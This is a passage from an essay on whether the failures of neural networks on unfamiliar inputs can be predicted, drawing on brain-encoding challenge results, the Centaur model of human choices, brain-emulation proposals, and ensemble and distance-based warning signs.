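| *Princess Mononoke* | Animated film | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-partout* | Children's television | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | Animated film | 0.1924 |
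| *Planet Earth* | Wildlife documentary | 0.1886 |
| Charlie Chaplin | Silent, black-and-white film | 0.1686 |

A person guessing the order beforehand might get the two ends right, but the middle is harder to guess. One animated film did almost as well as *Pulp Fiction*, and another did much worse. *Planet Earth* came second to last even though the training films included *Life*, another wildlife documentary.

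These scores can be low because the model fails or because the recordings are noisy. If a person's brain responds differently to the same film on two viewings, no model can predict both responses perfectly. If the two recordings correlate at r, d'Ascoli and colleagues estimate that the best possible score is √(2 / (1 + 1/r)), or about 0.63 for r = 0.25. They could calculate this limit only for two of the training films, which the participants had watched twice, so part of the low score for the silent film could come from less consistent brain responses. The climate study's relative error corrects for this kind of difference, but the film scores do not.

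The choice of network hardly affected the final ranking. In *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, Scotti and Tripathy (2025), members of the fourth-placed team, report that the first two teams used transformers, the third used recurrent networks and their own used only linear operations. The four scores ranged from 0.2085 to 0.2146, and Scotti and Tripathy attribute the order mostly to how each team averaged the predictions of many models. This is at most weak evidence against the architectural view, because all the leading teams took their inputs from large pretrained networks that had already processed the films.

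Other brain models have generalised better. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They froze the main part of the network and fitted the rest to new mice, again using only natural videos. The fitted models could predict how neurons would respond to moving dots, noise patterns and other artificial images. A model fitted to 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse predicted responses to drifting striped patches as accurately as one trained on more than an hour of recordings from that mouse alone.

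*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor to TRIBE, trained on data from 25 people and tested on 695 others. Without further training, the model predicted a new group's average response more accurately than most members' own recordings did. It also reproduced the results of classic experiments, such as the location of a brain region that responds strongly to faces.

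These successes fit the view that broad training data help, but they do not show how to predict a failure. The mouse, film and video game studies used different recordings, tasks and networks as well as different amounts of data, so comparing them cannot show why one generalised and another did not.

### Copying a person from brain recordings

The forum post *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* proposes training a neural network on recordings of a person's brain activity to produce an "em", an emulation of that person's mind. It argues that language models already behave in fairly human ways even though their architecture is very different from a brain's, so a neural network could probably carry out human-like thought. The post compares the training to distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's internal activity as well as its answers. Electrodes would record the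 brain activity of a volunteer, who acts as the teacher. If the volunteer were kind, the post expects the copy to be kind too.

The results on brain activity give this proposal limited support. They show that networks can learn part of the relationship between a film and the brain's response to it, and that some of this carries over to new films and people. They do not show that a network can reproduce thinking, because what a person thinks next depends on memories, goals and earlier thoughts as well as on the current image and sound. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the brain as a passive observer, not as an agent that produces behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) adds that such models do not directly explain how the brain's circuits generate the activity.

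The modest scores on unfamiliar films are not strong evidence against the proposal either. The challenge recordings gave one value per brain region every 1.49 seconds, while the post proposes using far more detailed data from electrodes. Even with better recordings, a running copy could still fail, because it would have to continue from its own previous state, whereas an encoding model can start afresh with each new scene. A small error could lead the copy into a state that never occurred in the recordings, which is the problem described by Ross and Bagnell's imitation-learning bound.

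If Byrnes is right, a frozen copy would also no longer learn the way the person would. The post partly accepts this limit and says that a human-level model without long-term memory would still be very useful. But its safety argument depends on the copy keeping the volunteer's character in new situations, and the copy's agreement with the volunteer in recorded situations is weak evidence that it will.

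The post suggests a cheaper first experiment in which a student network learns from noisy, incomplete measurements of a teacher network's internal state. This would be a good test of whether failures can be foreseen, because researchers can run the teacher on any input. They could see how much of the teacher's internal state the student must observe before the two agree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Centaur and human choices

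Another way to imitate people is to copy their choices without measuring their brains. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written versions of 160 psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, puts the training data at more than 10 million choices from about 60,000 participants. Centaur predicted choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Its developers also reported that it succeeded on tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure, and on a kind of task absent from its training.

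Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a participant chooses between options A and B for 40 rounds. A pays more for the first 20 rounds, then B does. The participant takes three rounds to notice the change, so she chooses A 23 times and then B 17 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of her last choice correctly predicts 38 of the 39 choices after her first, or 97%. If the same model plays by itself, starting with A, it keeps repeating its own last choice and never switches to B.

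*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar failure in Centaur. The model predicts a participant's choices accurately when it is given their earlier ones. When it generates its own choices, it tends to keep repeating the same one after the better option has changed, while people adapt. Users could not have detected this failure from the model's accuracy on real histories, but letting it play by itself on a task with known human results revealed it. The failure does not prove that Centaur follows the simple repetition rule.

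Other critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy shows about the mind. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He also notes that the developers initially presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, then tempered this claim in the published version. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating matching behaviour as evidence that the model shares the mechanisms of human thought. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that the model is general across domains.

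Centaur may still be useful without resembling a mind. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using it to simulate participants in new experiments and says such models can generate data that are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. It also says researchers must keep checking any such simulator against human data left out of its training. This is sensible, but it limits how much human testing a simulator can replace, because it would be most useful on unfamiliar tasks, where it also most needs checking.

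### Disagreement and confidence

Researchers can also look for warnings in the networks themselves, for example by training an ensemble (several networks with different seeds) and checking how much their predictions differ. This could work well for the sorting networks, because some seeds produced networks that sorted long lists and others did not. If the networks disagreed on a long list, a user would know that at least one was wrong.

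Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. For any input,

average squared error = (average prediction − right answer)² + variance of the predictions.

Disagreement between networks measures only the variance of their predictions. Suppose five ReLU networks have learned to square numbers up to 4, and for x = 8 they predict 46, 47, 47, 47 and 48. The predictions are within 2 of one another, but all are at least 16 below the right answer of 64. The random seeds make little difference here because every network continues in a nearly straight line beyond 4.

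When Rocha and colleagues tested an ordinary ensemble on the distance-from-a-centre target described earlier, the disagreement among its networks at new distances was only 9% as large as the ensemble's error. Averaging more networks of the same kind would reduce the effect of their random differences but would not correct the mistake they share.

A network's confidence can be misleading for a related reason. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that attention uses. If one of two answers scores 1 higher than the other, it gets a probability of 73%. If that gap grows in proportion to the input's distance from the data, it reaches 10 at ten times the distance, and the probability rises to 99.995%. Rocha and colleagues cite a result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. High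 confidence there may reflect the size of the input rather than evidence about the answer.

### Far from the data but already determined

Rocha and colleagues designed an experiment in which distance from the training data is a misleading guide to what the data can determine. The target was sin(x² + y²), whose peaks and troughs form rings around the origin. The training data were 1,200 points in a quarter of a ring, with radii between 1 and 2.2. The test points had radii between 2.2 and 4.

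The target depends only on u = x² + y², the square of the radius, and repeats every time u increases by 2π, or about 6.28. In the training data, u ranges from 1 to 4.84. If subtracting 2π once or twice from a test point's u gives a number in this range, the target has the same value at that point as at a radius in the training data, so anyone who knows that the target repeats can work out the value from the data.

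| Radius of the test point | Distance from the training ring | u | u after subtracting whole periods | Determined by repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 6.25 | 6.25 | No |
| 3.0 | 0.8 | 9.00 | 2.72 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 1.3 | 12.25 | 5.97 | No |
| 3.9 | 1.7 | 15.21 | 2.64 | Yes |

In the experiment, repetition determined the answers at 56.3% of the distant test points. These points were on average 1.16 from the training data, compared with 0.82 for the undetermined points. In random pairs of one determined and one undetermined point, the determined point was farther away about 69% of the time. An ensemble of six networks also disagreed more about the determined points. Using low distance or low disagreement to identify the points that the data could determine would therefore have favored the undetermined ones.

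The ensemble did badly on both groups of points. Its error was 4.43 on the determined points and 4.21 on the others, although the target always stays between −1 and 1. Its disagreement was less than a quarter as large as its error in both groups. A search through short formulas, which could use the sine function, found the exact rule and predicted the determined points with almost no error. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine function, the search returned a wrong formula, but its poor fit to the training data revealed the mistake.

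The questions that could be answered from the data were more distant than those that could not, so distance was a misleading guide to which were answerable. It was not misleading about the ensemble's accuracy, because the ensemble was wrong on both groups and slightly worse on the more distant one. A user who ignored its predictions at every distant point would have been right to do so. Distance's false alarm about the answerable questions matters only to someone who has, or could find, a better model.

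The figure of 56.3% also depends on what the solver is allowed to assume, because data determine an answer only in combination with assumptions about the target. A sine wave is symmetrical about its peaks, and the training data include both a peak and the trough after it, so a solver who used this symmetry as well as the repetition could work out every distant point. Assuming only that the target was smooth would not determine any of those points exactly. The test used one target with no noise, so it shows that the two rankings can differ but not how often they do.

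### Why distance worked better for climate

Distance from the training data is a useful warning when nearby inputs need similar answers and the network's errors grow steadily with distance. Neighbouring states of the atmosphere mostly do need similar answers, and the emulators' errors grew roughly steadily. In the wave experiment, points far apart have the same answer whenever their values of u differ by a whole number of periods, which ordinary distance does not take into account.

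The climate exceptions have the same cause in a milder form. March to May looked distant when Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used every input to measure distance, but close when they used only the inputs that control radiation. A distance based on those inputs would have given a better forecast for that output. For the wave, the right distance would compare the values of u after subtracting whole periods. Choosing a good distance in both cases requires some knowledge of how the target works, and climate scientists have much more of it than brain researchers do. The order of the unfamiliar films shows how unreliable a general impression of similarity can be.

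Knowledge of the network also helps predict failure. The physical formulas and the standard networks were tested on the same seasons but lost very different amounts of accuracy, and a forecast based only on inputs would be the same for both. Disagreement between networks does depend on the networks, but it misses errors they share. The input-based forecast and disagreement can therefore fail on different inputs, so they would be worth testing together.

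### Evidence that would settle the question

Most of the results above relate a warning sign to failures that researchers had already measured. To show that failures are predictable, researchers would need to fix the warning sign and its threshold first, then test both on targets and networks not used to choose them. They should also report how many failures the test missed and how many good answers it rejected, because an overall correlation can hide both numbers.

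The comparison should include simple alternatives, such as accuracy on familiar inputs, to show how much a new measure adds. It should also include cases where the warning signs lead to different forecasts, such as inputs far from the training data that a known rule makes easy, and inputs close to it on which the networks trained from every seed make the same mistake.

Climate researchers could use the seasons to fit the relationship between error and distance from the training data, write down the expected error for a simulated warmer climate, and only then run the detailed simulation. Researchers who model brain activity could rank several new films by expected error before scanning anyone, then show each film twice to separate the model's errors from noise. Researchers testing Centaur could predict which tasks would make its own sequences of choices differ from people's, then recruit participants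 for those tasks.

The test results would have to stay hidden until the forecast was complete. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a later model for the six Algonauts films. Scores returned for those films were used to help choose how the model combined its predictions, so by the paper's own account the result is not an untouched test of out-of-distribution generalisation.
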